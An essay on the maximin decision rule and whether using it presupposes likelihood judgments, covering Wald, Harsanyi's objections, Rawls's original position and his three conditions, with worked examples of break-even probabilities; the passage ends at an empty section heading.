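# When it is reasonable to choose by the worst case, and whether that requires a judgment of likelihood

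## Maximin, uncertainty and the kinds of likelihood judgment

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Someone who follows it compares the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best, regardless of how likely those outcomes are. The name is short for *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the minima.

The statistician Abraham Wald set out maximin in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The economist John Harsanyi recalled in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin or some relative of it was the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists noticed how often it led to decisions that nobody would accept. By 1975, most of them held that a rational person maximises expected utility, which depends on probabilities. But maximin kept a following in two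 fields. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) to argue for principles of social justice. Later writers, surveyed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, used it to give a definite meaning to the idea that people should act against serious harms before science has established them.

Rawls held that maximin suits uncertain choices only when the situation has special features, and its defenders in the debate about precaution also restrict it. But it is unclear whether anyone can recognise the right situations without first judging how likely the outcomes are.

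### Options, circumstances and outcomes

Rawls explains the rule with a table. A person must choose one of three options, d1, d2 or d3. The world is in one of three circumstances, c1, c2 or c3 (decision theorists usually call them states), and the person does not know which one and cannot influence it. The outcome, a gain or loss in hundreds of dollars, depends on both the option and the circumstance. The last two columns are additions to Rawls's table.

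| Option | c1 | c2 | c3 | Worst outcome | Average if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.33 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.33 |
| d3 | −5 | 6 | 8 | −5 | 3 |

Under maximin the person chooses d3, since a loss of $500 is better than a loss of $700 or $800. But if c3 occurs, the person ends up $400 worse off than with d1 and $600 worse off than with d2.

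The main alternative is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. Rawls's entries are sums of money, so the calculation here gives an expected monetary gain, but the arithmetic is the same. If the three circumstances have probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the expectation of d1 is −7p1 + 8p2 + 12p3. If each probability is one third, d1 and d2 both come to 13/3, or about 4.33, and d3 comes to 3, so the option that maximin favours has the lowest expectation. But if c1 has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the expectations of d1, d2 and d3 are −3.6, −4.3 and −2.6, and d3 is best.

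In the revised edition of Rawls's book, the table has −5 for d3 in c1, but the sentence beneath it gives the worst result of d3 as a gain of five hundred dollars. Maximin leads to d3 on either figure. With a gain of 5, however, d3 would also have the highest average, 6.33, so the two rules would no longer conflict when the probabilities are equal.

Maximin requires much less information than expected utility does. The chooser needs only to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without knowing their probabilities or how much better one is than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the drawback of ignoring this information with a choice between two options. One yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome, 6, is better than 5. It would still favour the first if the 15 were 15,000, or if the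 chooser knew that the circumstance with the 5 had a probability of only 0.01.

When two options have equally bad worst outcomes, maximin as stated does not determine which to choose. *Minimizing Maximin*, a paper on Rawls's use of the rule, breaks such ties with a method Rawls recommends elsewhere in his theory, comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on until one option is better.

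### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Whether it makes sense to do without probabilities depends partly on whether the chooser has any. Decision theorists distinguish three situations, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines roughly as follows. Under risk, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, the chooser can list the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under ignorance, the chooser cannot list all the possible outcomes. The contrast between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, which is why many writers speak of "Knightian" uncertainty.

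Writers use different terms for these ideas. In *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, Peres (2021) uses "decision under ignorance" for choices in which the possible outcomes have no probability distribution. This is close to what Rawls calls uncertainty. The three definitions above apply below.

A deeper disagreement is over whether uncertainty in this sense ever leaves a rational person without probabilities. On the Bayesian view, which Harsanyi shared, a probability can be a measure of a person's confidence, revealed by the bets they would accept, so a chooser with no statistics can still have probabilities. One way to arrive at them is to use the principle of insufficient reason, which is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. In an example Rawls takes from Laplace, two urns hold black and red balls in different proportions, and someone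 is about to draw from one of them without knowing which. Laplace would assign each urn a probability of one half and calculate from there.

Peres distinguishes Laplace's principle, a rule for forming beliefs that people can then use to maximise expected utility as usual, from maximin, a rule for choosing actions that does not change their beliefs. A person can therefore follow maximin without thinking the worst case is likely, or having any other view about its probability. Harsanyi objected that such a person acts as if the worst case were certain.

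Maximin needs a list of possible outcomes, which is hard to draw up under ignorance. If the list is incomplete, the worst outcome on it may not be the worst that can happen. If the chooser adds every conceivable outcome, nearly every option will include some catastrophe, so someone has to decide which outcomes to list.

### The original position

Rawls and Harsanyi argued about maximin in what Rawls called the original position, a thought experiment about justice. The people in it, whom he calls the parties, have to agree on the principles that will govern their society's basic institutions, and they choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about subjects such as economics and psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they do not know their own characteristics, their own idea of a good life, or their social and historical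 circumstances. Since none of them can tailor the principles to their own advantage, Rawls takes what they agree on to be fair.

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first secures equal basic liberties for everyone. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls connects these principles to maximin by saying that a person would choose them for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place". He claims that the parties' situation makes it rational for them to be as cautious as if they had such an enemy, though he does not suppose that they believe they have one.

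Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment in the 1950s and drawn a utilitarian conclusion from it. Suppose that a society has n members with well-being levels u1, u2, …, un, and that a person behind the veil assumes an equal chance of being any of them. The person's expected well-being is then (u1 + u2 + … + un)/n, the average for the society, so a rational chooser will want institutions that maximize this average. Rawls replied that nothing the parties know about their society supports the assumption of equal chances. It rests only on the principle of insufficient reason, which he thought too weak a basis for such an important decision, one that the parties must also be able to defend to their descendants.

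Interpretations differ on how much the veil hides. Rawls writes that it excludes all knowledge of likelihoods. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, reads him more narrowly. On his reading, the parties may not assign probabilities to being this or that person, but they may use well-founded probabilities for the risks that people in their society will face. The original position would then mix uncertainty with risk. In another respect it is closer to ignorance, because Rawls says that the parties cannot even enumerate the possible circumstances. This is his reason for claiming only "a relation" between his principles and the maximin rule.

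### Five kinds of likelihood judgment

The claim that maximin "presupposes a judgment of likelihood" can mean at least five things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The most demanding kind of likelihood judgment is a numerical probability, such as a forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain. Standard expected utility theory requires one for every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) questions such precision, asking why someone who puts the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 at 0.75 should not put it at 0.75001. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* records that John Maynard Keynes had already argued in 1921 that nobody can put a numerical value on the probability of every argument.

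People often judge a likelihood only to within a range or a bound. A traveller may think she has at most a one-in-five chance of missing her connection, and have no more exact view. Judging by a range instead of a single number can affect what people choose, as in a problem that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, so the probability of drawing blue is between 0 and 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", though some experiments find this pattern less common than its fame suggests. No single probability for blue fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Both preferences make sense if a person judges each bet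 by its lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". This person is cautious about unknown chances but still uses what is known about them, which a follower of maximin would ignore.

A person can judge one event more likely than another without assigning a probability to either. A commuter, for example, can be sure that the bus is more likely to be late than the train without knowing how often either is late. A person may also be unable to compare two events, which is different from judging them equally likely. Someone who values two bets exactly equally will choose whichever one has a dollar added to it, while someone who cannot compare them may remain undecided even then. A critic of Laplace's principle could say that it treats the lack of a comparison as a judgment of equality.

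Another kind of likelihood judgment is that an outcome is, or is not, too improbable to count. Harsanyi makes one in passing when he imagines a New Yorker who must choose between a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. He assumes that the person's chances of dying soon from any other cause "can be taken to be zero". Most people plan their lives on assumptions of this sort. Without it, death would be the worst outcome of both jobs, and a first comparison of worst outcomes would end in a tie. Maximin favours the job in New York only because Harsanyi counts death in a plane crash as a possible outcome but excludes death from other causes, such as a heart attack.

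Finally, a chooser may judge the quality of the evidence. Suppose that two restaurants have the same average rating, one from nine hundred reviews and the other from three. The evidence favours each equally strongly, but there is far more of it for the first. Keynes called this amount the "weight of argument". The more common phrase "weight of evidence" is ambiguous, as Peden (2018) notes, because lawyers use it to mean the balance of the evidence, or which side it favours. Evidence can also be poor because it conflicts, or because it is unspecific, as when someone knows only that a coin's bias towards heads lies somewhere between 2/3 and 1. Strictly speaking, a judgment about the quality of evidence concerns the grounds for likelihood judgments and is not itself one. It belongs on the list because Rawls's case for maximin begins with such a judgment, that knowledge of likelihoods is impossible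 or at best very insecure.

These differences matter most for the suspicion that maximin depends on a hidden probability threshold, a fixed level such as one in a million below which a chooser ignores an outcome. To apply a threshold, the chooser must be able to place each outcome above or below it. An exact probability is not needed, since an upper bound below the threshold or a lower bound above it is enough. But judging one outcome more likely than another is usually not enough. The commuter's judgment that the bus is more likely to be late than the train is true if the bus is late nine days in ten and the train eight, and also if the bus is late two days in a thousand and the train one. A comparison with a known probability does set a bound. For example, someone who thinks four degrees of warming less likely than at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin has put its probability below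 3/4. A judgment about the quality of the evidence does not fix a level, and very poor evidence may leave a range of probabilities so wide that it extends to both sides of any threshold.

Even someone who judges an outcome too improbable to count need not rely on a general threshold. Harsanyi sets aside the other causes of death without saying how small a chance must be to be ignored. He is not committed to dismissing an equally small chance in a different decision, as he would be if he used a threshold. So showing that every user of maximin makes some judgment about likelihood would not show that every user relies on a threshold. Which of the five, if any, must a chooser settle before it is reasonable to use maximin?

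## Harsanyi's objection that maximin treats the worst case as certain

Harsanyi claimed that maximin gives absurd advice and that every rational chooser acts as if they had numerical probabilities, whether they mean to or not. He also claimed that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of about one, which he thought was a very bad estimate. These three claims need separate treatment because the advice could be absurd even if it implied no probability, and a choice could imply some probability for the worst outcome without implying near certainty.

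### Absurd advice

Harsanyi's main example is the choice between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which carries a very small chance of dying in a crash. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is therefore death, which is worse than a dull job, so maximin favours New York, however unlikely the crash and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

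He traces the absurdity to a failure of continuity. Roughly, continuity requires that a small enough change in the probabilities leave a strict preference unchanged. The person prefers the Chicago job if the flight is perfectly safe, so they should still prefer it if the chance of a crash is tiny, perhaps one in a billion. Under maximin, however, Chicago is better only when the probability of a crash is exactly zero. At any higher probability it is worse, and one in a billion counts against it as heavily as one in two. Maximin therefore ignores every difference in likelihood except the one between impossible and possible, and the whole decision can depend on that difference.

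Harsanyi makes the same complaint about the original position. A party who follows maximin there has to judge each possible society "as if he were sure" of being its worst-off member. This reasoning leads to Rawls's difference principle, the part of his second principle that deals with economic inequalities. Harsanyi tests the principle with the case of a doctor who has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the second patient, who is worse off, but common sense and utilitarianism favour the first, who would gain far more.

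Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that the example has nothing to do with scale. A whole country may have to decide whether its scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision could affect hundreds of thousands of people. He seems right. But on the question of likelihood, the medical example is weaker evidence than the example of the two jobs. Someone could favour the dying patient because they think the worst off have a special moral claim, without having followed any rule for uncertain choices, whereas the traveller who turns down Chicago has no such moral reason.

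The example of the jobs succeeds as an objection to using maximin on all occasions, and both Rawls and Harsanyi came to say so. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) called it "simply irrational" to use the rule for every decision under risk or uncertainty, and said that he and Harsanyi had never disagreed about this. He defended it only as a rule of thumb for the special conditions of the original position. Harsanyi granted that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but only where it does about as well as expected utility. It remains in dispute whether using maximin even once requires taking a view about how likely the worst case is.

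### Whether every choice reveals a probability

To show that nobody can avoid probabilities, Harsanyi offers the reader two bets on an election. One pays $100 if candidate X wins, the other pays $100 if X does not win, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both are free, so it would be irrational to refuse both. If the reader bets on X, Harsanyi infers that they give X at least a one-half probability of winning. If they bet against X, he infers a probability of at most one half. Either way, he thinks they have chosen a probability, even if they never thought of one.

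The inference works for someone who picks the bet that seems more likely to pay, but not for someone who follows maximin. Both bets have the same worst outcome, winning nothing, and the same second-worst outcome, winning $100, so maximin doesn't favor either one, even if second-worst outcomes are used to break ties. Someone who then picks the bet on X by tossing a coin would have done the same if X had been far ahead in the polls, or far behind. Their choice is consistent with giving X a probability of one half or more, but it is not evidence that they do.

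Harsanyi argues from Bayesian theory as well as from the bets. Bayesian theorists have proved, he says, that a person whose behaviour satisfies a few postulates of rationality "simply cannot help acting as if he used subjective probabilities". More exactly, such a person acts as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. One postulate he gives is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Another is that a chance of a more valuable prize is better than the same chance of a less valuable one. He says the rest are more technical but just as compelling.

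Under the theorem, people whose choices fit a certain pattern choose as if they were calculating with probabilities. They need not have done any calculating, or agree with the numbers. Rawls makes a similar point about utilities. He remarks that any conception of justice can be expressed as maximising a "suitably doctored utility function", and that this trivial formal fact shows nothing about what the conception contains. Harsanyi could accept all this, because he accuses followers of maximin only of behaving as if they held a strange belief.

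### How likely the worst case would have to be

If a follower of maximin behaves like someone with a probability, it should be possible to work out which one. Take a choice between a safe option, which yields the same utility whatever happens, and a risky one. The risky option yields g more than the safe one if things go well, and L less if they go badly. If the probability of the bad outcome is p, the expected advantage of taking the risk is

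(1 − p)g − pL.

This is positive when p is small and negative when p is large. It is zero when g = p(g + L), which gives the break-even probability:

p* = g/(g + L).

A person who maximises expected utility takes the risk if p is below p* and plays safe if p is above it. So if such a person plays safe, an observer can infer only that p is at least p*.

Harsanyi gives no utilities for the two jobs. Suppose that death is worth 0, the poor job 99 and the good job 100. The possible gain from flying to Chicago is then 1 and the possible loss is 99, so p* is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Choosing New York implies only that the probability of a crash is at least 1 per cent. That is still an absurd estimate for a scheduled flight, and Harsanyi is right that the choice would be foolish, but a 1 per cent chance is far from certainty.

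The break-even probability p* rises as the jobs move further apart in value. If the poor job is worth 50, p* is 50 per cent, and if it is worth 1, which is hardly better than death, p* is 99 per cent. p* depends only on the ratio of g to L, so it is low when the chooser has little to gain and a lot to lose, and high in the opposite case.

In Rawls's three-by-three table, d3 has the highest expected utility once the probability of c1 exceeds 60 per cent, if the sums of money can stand for utilities and c2 and c3 are equally likely. Averaged over c2 and c3, d1 yields 10 and d3 yields 7, so choosing d1 over d3 gains 3. In c1, d1 yields −7 and d3 yields −5, so the same choice loses 2. The break-even probability of c1 is therefore 3/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent. Comparing d2 with d3 gives about 54 per cent. If c2 and c3 are not equally likely, the probability of c1 above which d3 is best can be anywhere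 from 50 to about 67 per cent. Someone who chooses d3 may well be a pessimist, but they need not be certain that c1 will occur.

All these calculations take the utilities as given, but an observer usually does not know them. A single choice then leaves two unknowns, how likely the person thinks the bad outcome is and how much they care about it. Later in the paper, Harsanyi himself takes the odds as known and infers the utilities. He imagines someone who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. He infers that this person cares at least a thousand times as much about having $1,000 as about having $5, rather than that they overestimate the chance of winning. By the same reasoning, a traveller who knows the accident statistics and still turns down Chicago may care very little about the difference between the jobs.

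This excuse becomes less plausible as the chance of a crash gets smaller. If the chance is one in ten million, turning down the Chicago job maximises expected utility only if the difference in utility between the two jobs is no more than a ten-millionth of the difference between the Chicago job and death. Harsanyi stipulates a strong preference for the Chicago job, and it is hard to believe that anyone with a strong preference would value the difference so little.

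### One choice and a policy

Rawls himself supplied an example for which Harsanyi's phrase "probability one (or nearly one)" is accurate. It is a series of tables, one for each whole number n:

| Option | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | n |
| Second row | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin always favours the second row, because 1/n is more than 0. But as n grows, the second row gives less protection in c1, and the chooser gives up more in c2. Taking the first row gains n − 1 in c2 and loses 1/n in c1, so the break-even probability of c1 is (n − 1)/(n − 1 + 1/n). The table below compares this with the earlier examples.

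| Choice | Possible gain g | Possible loss L | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs, poor job worth 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Two jobs, poor job worth 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| d1 against d3, c2 and c3 equally likely | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Rawls's series, n = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Rawls's series, n = 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.989 |
| Rawls's series, n = 100 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Rawls says that following maximin and choosing the second row may be reasonable for "some smallish number", but that at some point in the series it must become irrational not to choose the first. He discusses the series because it resembles an objection to the difference principle. He admits that it would be extraordinary if the justice of raising the prospects of the better off by a billion dollars depended on whether the worst off gained or lost a penny.

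Rawls gives what he calls part of an answer, that the difference principle will never have to weigh a billion dollars for the better off against a penny for the worst off. A society that follows his principles already secures equal liberties and fair opportunity. The better off can then improve their prospects only in ways that also help the worst off, for example when higher pay covers the cost of training. He also expects competition and wider education to keep large inequalities from lasting.

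This answer is about which tables people will face, and it does not change what maximin would recommend in the others. It also depends on claims about how competitive economies work, which a critic could dispute. And it doesn't help someone who wants to apply maximin beyond a society's basic institutions, because nothing ensures that the possible gains and losses from a new drug, for example, will stay in moderate proportion to each other.

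The series does show where the idea of near-certainty comes from. A person who plays safe once reveals at most a lower bound on their probability for the bad outcome, and that bound may be only 1 per cent. If they would play safe whatever the payoffs, their probability would have to be at least g/(g + L) for every possible gain g and loss L. This fraction approaches one as g grows relative to L, so their probability would have to be one. A lower probability is enough if the ratio of gain to loss is limited. For example, if the possible gain is never more than 99 times the possible loss, a probability of 99 per cent justifies playing safe every time.

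Harsanyi's claim that a follower of maximin treats the worst possibility as certain or nearly certain "in any given case" is too strong. It is true of a policy of following maximin whatever the payoffs, and of single cases like the later tables in Rawls's series, but it is false of the traveller who values the poor job at 99. An observer also could not easily find out that someone had a policy of following maximin whatever the payoffs. Nobody ever chooses between New York and the same flight at every possible salary, so the evidence would have to be what the person says they would do, or their avowed commitment to the rule. Rawls disowned this general policy, so the charge against it does not apply to him.

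### A choice that no probability explains

In the examples so far, some probability has always made the maximin choice the best one, but this is not true in every case. Suppose the prize in each of the two election bets is worth 10 units of utility, and the person can instead choose to receive 4 units whoever wins.

| Option | X wins | X loses | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bet against X | 0 | 10 | 0 |
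| B, bet on X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, sure payment | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximin favours C. If the probability that X wins is q, the expected utility of A is 10(1 − q), that of B is 10q, and that of C is 4. C is better than A only if q is above 0.6, and better than B only if q is below 0.4, so no probability makes C the best option.

So Harsanyi's claim cannot be literally true here. The worst possibility for someone who chooses A is that X wins, and for someone who chooses B it is that X loses. To arrive at C by treating the worst possibility as certain, the person would have to be sure while assessing A that X will win, and sure while assessing B that X will lose. Since the supposed certainty changes with the option, it cannot be a probability for X's winning, however pessimistic.

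Belief in an enemy would explain the choice better. Peres describes followers of maximin as acting as if nature were playing a game against them in which whatever one side gains the other loses. If such an adversary could see the person's bet and then decide the election, C would clearly be best. But the person would have to think that the result depends on their bet, and Rawls rules out that dependence when he sets up his own table.

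Somebody who chooses C may have a fair amount of information about the election. Suppose they can only narrow X's chances to between 30 and 70 per cent, and judge each option by its lowest expected utility within that range. A and B both come to 3, and C comes to 4. They may even know the exact probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving special attention to the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically, as if the probabilities were unfavourable, when one cannot assign sharp ones. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse scenarios more attention even when the probabilities are available.

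Peres mentions a theory of this second sort by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a decision depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as on probabilities and preferences. In a simple version, the person values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the improvement's probability. Suppose that this function is the square. If X has an even chance, A is worth 0 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 10), or 2.5, and so is B. The person therefore chooses C, even though they know that the election is a toss-up.

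Maximin is the extreme case, in which an improvement on the worst outcome counts for nothing unless it is certain. The worst outcome then has all the weight in the decision, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.001. So the probability of one that Harsanyi infers from the behaviour of people who follow maximin may measure how much they care about the worst outcome rather than how likely they think it is.

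### Whether breaking the postulates condemns maximin

Harsanyi moves from the general theorem to maximin with the phrase "by the same token", but the theorem applies only to people who satisfy its postulates, and followers of maximin do not. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and another offers an even chance of $100 or nothing. Harsanyi's postulate about prizes makes the first gamble better, but maximin ranks them equally because the worst outcome of each is nothing. Comparing the second-worst outcomes would break the tie, but it would not fix the failure of continuity in the example of the jobs, and standard versions of the theory include some form of continuity among their technical postulates.

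A defender of maximin can therefore reply that its followers do not overestimate the probability of the worst case, because their choices do not express a probability. But this defence is awkward, since it requires admitting that they break what Harsanyi regards as conditions of rational choice. If those conditions are sound, maximin is irrational anyway, and Harsanyi's talk of near-certainty is just a figurative way of making that point.

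Choosing the sure payment C is also open to an objection that does not depend on the probability that X wins. The person could toss a fair coin to decide between A and B. Whoever wins the election, this gives them an even chance of 10 units, an expected utility of 5, which is better than C. A person who accepts expected utility for coins and keeps maximin for elections should therefore prefer the toss. Maximin as Gustafsson states it, which ranks prospects by their worst possible final outcome, still favours C because the toss might end in nothing, but it ignores the coin's probabilities, which the person undoubtedly has.

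However, people often make choices that no assignment of probabilities explains, and do not feel that they have made a mistake. Peres reports a version of Ellsberg's problem with two urns of red and white balls. Many people would rather draw from the urn whose proportions they know, whichever colour wins the prize, and they often stay attracted to that urn even after they notice that their choices are inconsistent.

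This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the postulates are less compelling than Harsanyi thought. Peres suggests that people treat the two choices as if they involved separate urns, and that they might change their minds if they saw them as a single bet. He also cites experiments by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve in which the preference weakened once people were assured that a random process, with no human interference, would decide the outcome. Some of the caution may therefore come from a suspicion that someone has rigged the urn, which is a reasonable judgment about likelihood and consistent with the postulates.

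The economist Nehring discusses a related dispute about ambiguity aversion. Its critics point out that it is hard to explain convincingly how ambiguity-averse people should make a series of decisions over time. Nehring agrees, but doubts that this is enough to reject ambiguity aversion. He says one could instead argue that if ambiguity aversion is rational, the difficulties may be a real part of life under ambiguity, and people may have to get used to them.

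A defender of maximin can make the same reversal, but it is only as strong as the case for the rule. In the example of the jobs, it is much more obvious that a person may take an ordinary flight than that they must always avoid the worst possible outcome, so the violation is a reason to reject the rule, not the postulates. It is less obvious that someone who takes the sure 4 units, knowing nothing about either candidate, has made a mistake. Restricting maximin to special occasions also removes much of the conflict. The postulates apply to patterns of preference across many choices, and a single choice of a safe option over a risky one never violates them, because some probability will always fit it. A choice among three options can violate them, as the election bets show, so some conflict remains.

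### Missing information and false beliefs

One of Rawls's remarks looks like a direct reply to the charge of near-certainty. He says that the parties in the original position are as cautious as if an enemy were to assign them their places, but that they should not reason from false premises. The veil of ignorance does not make them do so, because "an absence of information is not misinformation".

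Harsanyi does not claim that the parties must believe they will be the worst off, so this reply, though good against that claim, does not answer him. He grants that someone who follows maximin may not think in terms of probabilities at all. But if their choice is foolish because it amounts to grossly overestimating the probability of the worst case, it has the same consequences whether or not they estimated that probability. A traveller who turns down the Chicago job because they have never looked up an accident rate has no false beliefs about flying, but still ends up with the dull job.

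The remark has some force against Harsanyi's own assumption of equal chances, for which the parties have no evidence. But Harsanyi also interprets the assumption as expressing the moral principle that everyone's interests should have the same weight at the outset, rather than as a claim about likelihood. On this reading, it needs no evidence about anyone's chances, so Rawls's point about information does not apply to it.

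Rawls thinks the parties could justify a decision based on maximin to their descendants more easily than one based on equal chances. Harsanyi thinks the reverse, because anyone but the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had voted to give the worst off undue priority, leaving the complainant without, say, a life-saving drug or a much-wanted education. The ancestor could truthfully reply that they had no idea who would need the drug. But this would explain only why they did not rely on probabilities, not why they gave the worst position so much weight, which is what the descendant wants to know.

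A lack of information about likelihoods cannot by itself explain why someone should look only at the worst outcomes rather than only at the best. A person who ranked options by their best possible outcomes, and took the first row in each of Rawls's tables, would also ignore likelihoods and would have no more false beliefs than a follower of maximin. If maximin is reasonable and this rule is not, the reason must lie partly in what the person stands to gain and lose.

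## Rawls's three conditions for using maximin

In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls concedes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", then gives three conditions for using it. He says in a footnote that he borrowed them from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). Rawls does not name them, but they could be called the likelihood, small-gain and grave-risk conditions.

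The likelihood condition is that the chooser has some reason for "sharply discounting" estimates of probability. Rawls grants that the most natural rule is to choose the option with the highest expected gain, so a chooser who ignores likelihoods needs a justification. The justification Rawls offers is that knowledge of likelihoods is impossible, or at best extremely insecure. He adds that people have more reason to be sceptical of calculations of expected gain when the decision is fundamental and they must justify it to others.

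The small-gain condition is that the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum, which is the worst outcome they could get by following maximin. The grave-risk condition is that the options they reject have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

Rawls says the conditions work best together. Consider a retired teacher whose pension pays for everything she wants. A stranger offers to exchange it for shares in a new company that has published no accounts. She cannot estimate the company's chances, more money would hardly change her life, and the company's failure would leave her destitute. All three conditions hold, and she would be sensible to keep the pension. But if she needed a large sum for an operation to save her sight, the small-gain condition would fail, and refusing would no longer be obviously right. If the stranger wanted only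 a hundredth of her pension, the worst outcome would be a nuisance, and she could reasonably accept or refuse. And if reliable records showed that such companies almost never fail, it would be unreasonable to ignore them.

### How the original position meets the conditions

Rawls claims that the original position has these features "to a very high degree". The veil of ignorance satisfies the likelihood condition, and the parties have a further reason to distrust estimates of probability because they must justify their choice to their descendants.

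To show that the small-gain condition holds, Rawls relies on his two principles of justice. If they are workable and compatible with reasonable efficiency, they guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and the parties may have little reason to try for more. He devotes much of the second part of his book to showing that the principles are satisfactory in this way. He considers the argument "practically decisive" if he can also establish the priority of liberty, which forbids a society to trade equal basic liberties for economic gains. The parties would then not want to risk the minimum for greater wealth.

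Rawls illustrates the grave-risk condition with the principle of utility, a rival to his own principles. Some people have held that it could justify serious infringements of liberty, if not slavery or serfdom, when the benefits to the rest of society were large enough. Rawls says he need not consider whether this is true, because he uses the claim only to illustrate how a conception of justice may allow outcomes that the parties could not accept. Since they have a satisfactory alternative, he thinks it would be unwise, if not irrational, for them to risk such outcomes.

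Utilitarians reply, as Rawls reports a few pages later, that given what human societies are like, calculations of utility normally count against denying people liberty. This is a claim about likelihood, and the parties could consider it because the veil does not hide general facts about society. To dismiss it, Rawls has to say either that the evidence for it is poor or that "normally" is not good enough when so much is at stake.

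### What Rawls changed later

Many readers thought Rawls had derived the difference principle from maximin. In Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, the economist Anthony de Jasay worried that Rawls would become known for having "proved by game theory" that prudent people should live by maximin, a myth that Rawls would be the first to disavow. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Rawls later acknowledged the misconception about the difference principle and his part in creating it.

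Rawls had started to correct it in the 1970s. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the maximin rule for uncertain choices and the maximin criterion of equity "two very different things". The criterion of equity ranks distributions by how well the worst-off people do, even if everyone knows who they are. He gave reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule.

In a reply to two critics, Rawls (1974) presented the parties' aversion to risk "as a consequence, not as an assumption". Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, quotes him as saying that stipulating maximin "would indeed have been no argument at all". If Rawls had just given the parties a timid temperament, their choice would have reflected only that temperament, and we could have learned nothing about justice from it. Their caution has to follow from what they know and what they have at stake.

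Rawls restated the argument most fully in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), where he divides it into two comparisons. The first is between his two principles and the principle of average utility. The second keeps equal liberties and fair opportunity in place and compares only the difference principle with average utility combined with a social minimum. Rawls uses the maximin conditions in the first comparison, where liberties are at stake, but not to defend the difference principle. He had already admitted in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* that the case for the difference principle is "less evident".

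He also relaxed the conditions. He now thinks that if the worst outcomes of the other options are altogether intolerable, this is enough to justify maximin, provided that the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the likelihood condition holds at least in part. He gives the likelihood condition a fairly minor role to avoid difficult questions about the nature of probability. He stipulates only that well-founded probabilities must rest on some established facts or well-supported beliefs, which he says fits every interpretation of probability except a general Bayesian one, the kind Harsanyi holds. Rawls thus sets aside, without refuting, the view that a rational chooser always has probabilities, and tries to make his argument depend mostly on the other two conditions.

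Rawls also supports the grave-risk condition by pointing out that the parties are making an agreement. A gambler can take a chance and intend to recover if things go badly. But people who make an agreement in good faith must be reasonably convinced that they can honour it, and this one is permanent. Rawls concludes that the parties cannot agree to principles that might put them in a position they could not accept, if other principles would keep them out of such a position under all conditions.

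As stated, this reason for looking at the worst outcome does not depend on how likely that outcome is. But people sign mortgages knowing that illness or unemployment may prevent them from paying, and nobody thinks they are acting in bad faith when the chance is small. So either the unacceptable position must be more than a remote possibility, or good faith must require more in a permanent agreement about justice than in a mortgage.

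### The likelihood judgments in the conditions

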